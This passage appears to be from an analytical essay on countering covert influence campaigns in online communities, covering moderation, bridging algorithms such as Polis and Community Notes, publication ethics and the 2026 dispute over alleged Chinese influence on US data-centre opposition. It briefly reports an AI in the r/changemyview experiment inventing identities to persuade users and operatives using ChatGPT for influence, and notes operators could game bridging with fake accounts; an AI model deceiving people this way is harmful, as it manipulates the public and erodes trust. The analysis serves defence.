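A forum's moderators can remove fake accounts regardless of what they post, so they don't have to judge whether a framing is divisive. They know the local slang and may notice a newcomer who has strong views about a local place but doesn't know where it is. But moderators seem to miss a lot. The "OrdinAIry People" network survived on Telegram, and the experiment on r/changemyview went undetected.

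Stricter checks would catch more fake accounts. A forum could ask members to prove that they live in the town, but this would deter people who need anonymity, such as a council employee who opposes the council's plan. It could also limit how often new accounts can post, but this would annoy people who have just moved in. Moderators are mostly unpaid, and examining suspicious accounts leaves them less time to calm arguments.

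### Ranking by agreement across factions

A platform can also change what people see first. Most feeds promote posts that get a lot of reactions, while "bridging" systems promote posts that people on different sides approve of. Polis, a free program that Taiwan's vTaiwan project used in a dispute over Uber in 2015, is one of the best known. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply, so there is no thread in which to start a fight. The software groups people who vote alike and then scores each statement:

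support in a group = (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

consensus score = support in group A × support in group B

The extra 1 and 2 prevent a statement with a single vote from scoring 100%. If there are more than two groups, the software multiplies the support in all of them. Suppose 98 people from group A and 18 from group B vote on two statements about the library:

| Statement | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Overall agreement | Consensus score |
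|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the old branch | 89 (support 0.90) | 1 (support 0.10) | 78% | 0.09 |
| Publish the costs | 69 (support 0.70) | 13 (support 0.70) | 71% | 0.49 |

A simple count would put closing the branch first because group A is so much larger. Polis puts publishing the costs first because low support in either group pulls the score down. A statement that an operator wrote for one faction would therefore get little prominence, even if everyone in that faction approved of it.

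Community Notes does something similar without sorting people into groups. Its basic model predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software adjusts these numbers until the predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible, and X shows a note if its helpfulness is high enough. Suppose the first two terms are zero and the raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1. If the first camp gives a note an average of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1, the software can fit these averages with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.4. Those numbers stay the same if 90 of the 100 raters come from the first camp, although the note's plain average would then be 0.82. Support from one side therefore counts mostly towards the note's viewpoint rather than its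 helpfulness.

In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues found in a test on Twitter that people who saw notes chosen this way were less likely to share the corrected posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note reduced reposts after it appeared by 46%, but total reposts by only 12%. This implies that roughly three quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared. Waiting for people on both sides to agree takes time, and most proposed notes never appear.

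Both results concern misleading posts, and a note can't correct an accurate story posted by a fake resident. There is less evidence about whether bridging makes factions like each other more. After X changed how it selected notes, Community Notes contributors divided less along the usual lines but rated one another's notes more negatively. Piccardi and colleagues made partisans slightly warmer towards the other party, but they did so by moving hostile posts down, not by moving widely approved ones up. Polis's successes come mostly from case studies of people who chose to take part. In Taiwan, Polis helped find points of agreement that informed new rules for Uber, but nobody compared the participants with a similar group who had argued in the ordinary way.

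A randomized study of a related method is more encouraging. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had a language model draft statements for small groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. A second program predicted how each member would rank the drafts and picked the one with the broadest support. Participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, participants knew they were there to find agreement, and people seldom visit online forums for that purpose.

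Bridging disadvantages minorities with a real grievance. If one group dislikes hearing that elderly residents can't reach the new library, that complaint will score badly even if it is true. It seems reasonable to use bridging to choose which proposals a council discusses first, but risky to use it to decide which complaints anyone sees. An operator could also create accounts in both factions and have them approve the same statement, so bridging still requires someone to remove fake accounts.

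### Publishing maps of a community's divisions

Polis shows participants a map of their own factions, so they have already accepted that such a map can be public. Scholars who study a forum from outside face a harder decision about whether to publish one, because the forum's members never asked for it. A paper might list the groups, the dispute that best separates them and the wording each side finds most offensive, which would help a foreign contractor who knew nothing about the community to divide it.

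Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, suggest comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The comparison depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can use it. For a national dispute, both considerations favour publication. Anyone can learn from a newspaper that Americans disagree about immigration, and labelling a few thousand posts costs a few dollars. For a small community, the attacker may gain more, but so may the moderators, who can talk to both factions before an attacker exploits the quarrel.

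Openness also lets other people find mistakes. A classifier that misreads one group's sarcasm can show a division that doesn't exist, and nobody will notice if the posts, labels and instructions are secret. Residents may also have a right to know what a researcher says about them. When the moderators of r/changemyview released the comments from the Zurich experiment, outsiders could see how often the AI had invented an identity.

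The case for withholding is strongest for data about individuals. A list of which residents belong to which faction adds little to most findings but could help someone harass them. Researchers could publish their methods and totals, share individual records only with other researchers who agree to protect them, and tell the moderators their findings first. It would also be hard to justify publishing a ranking of untested messages by how badly they would split a particular town, since this would help an operator much more than it would help a reader check the study. But withholding too much would also do harm, because contractors would continue this research in private while the public knew less about how well it worked.

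### When genuine opponents come under suspicion

Exposing a covert campaign can discredit people who sincerely hold the same opinion. OpenAI tried to avoid this in June 2026 by describing the argument over American data centres as legitimate. Its lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, told reporters that "the debate existed already", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. Even so, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to fuel Republicans' and AI supporters' claims of foreign meddling.

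Those claims were already circulating. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that in May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for local opposition. On the day OpenAI published its findings, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate a different accusation, that foreign money was paying for American campaign groups. His letter relied on a report by a cryptocurrency advocacy group, not on OpenAI's findings. Evidence that a Chinese contractor ran fake accounts does not support Cotton's accusation, but the two are easy to confuse.

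People who see a real threat have some good arguments. China benefits if the US builds fewer data centres, and FDD points to a precedent from 2022, when Chinese accounts posed as Texans to oppose a rare earths plant. Cotton's letter describes a network of nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American in Shanghai, and says that foreign-funded charities have given American advocacy groups more than $2 billion. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that X said in August it had found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about AI and energy in a way that could manipulate the debate. A government that waited for proof of harm might act too late.

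Some of these people also avoid dismissing the opposition. Cotton accepts in his letter that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said there were legitimate questions about data centres and hoped people on all sides would treat one another with respect.

However, there is little evidence of a large foreign role. The 200 accounts were 0.1% of those X had found. Graphika, which had followed the debate for a year, told WIRED that Americans were leading it. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* describes two exceptions Graphika knew of: a network of AI-generated personas that occasionally mentioned technology companies, and Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may have existed only to make money. Industry groups have listed posts by foreign accounts, but they admitted to Axios that they couldn't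 say precisely how many posts came from China or its proxies. Some of their examples repeated accurate news reports.

Opposition is also far too common for a few hundred accounts to explain. A Gallup poll in May found that 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. A Harvard and MIT poll found only 32% opposed, but even that is tens of millions of people. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the main reports and judged the foreign effect negligible next to the local backlash. Masley describes himself as pro-market and has no sympathy for the anti-growth politics behind much of the opposition, so he isn't an activist defending allies. Ben Green of the University of Michigan told Hindi that anyone who doubts the opposition is real should go to a town hall meeting.

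The accusations have already targeted people with no known link to China. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre in Utah, called two local organizations Chinese "cells" and named some of their current and former employees. One of the organizations, Alliance for a Better Utah, said O'Leary had claimed it was receiving millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Brumfiel checked its tax records and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly what it had been for a decade. Both organizations denied the claim, and O'Leary did not respond to Brumfiel's questions.

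In September, President Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and two days later the Justice Department warned the public about the penalties for acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, reads the warning as a threat to ordinary protesters, although it named no protest. In *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, the law firm Wiley treats it as a reminder of existing law but says enforcement may increase. That law applies only to people who act for a foreign principal, for example at its request or under its direction, so merely agreeing with Beijing about electricity prices isn't enough. A resident without a lawyer might not know this and might stay home from protests.

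Even better detection would flag many real people, because genuine opponents greatly outnumber fake ones. Suppose 200 fake accounts and 100,000 real people post against data centres. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real people will flag 180 fake accounts and 1,000 real people, so about 85% of those it flags will be real. The detector will be less accurate if it also treats a person's opinion as a sign of foreign control.

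Investigators can reduce the harm by accusing people only when there is evidence of payments, instructions or shared control of accounts, and by stating a campaign's reach as prominently as its origin. OpenAI did the second fairly well, but the accusations continued. *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that a Texas congressman had asked the Justice Department to look into Chinese influence on opposition to a $5 billion project in Maryland. Residents there who dislike the project for their own reasons now have to argue about their loyalty as well as their water and electricity, which would suit an operator who wanted to turn them against their neighbours.
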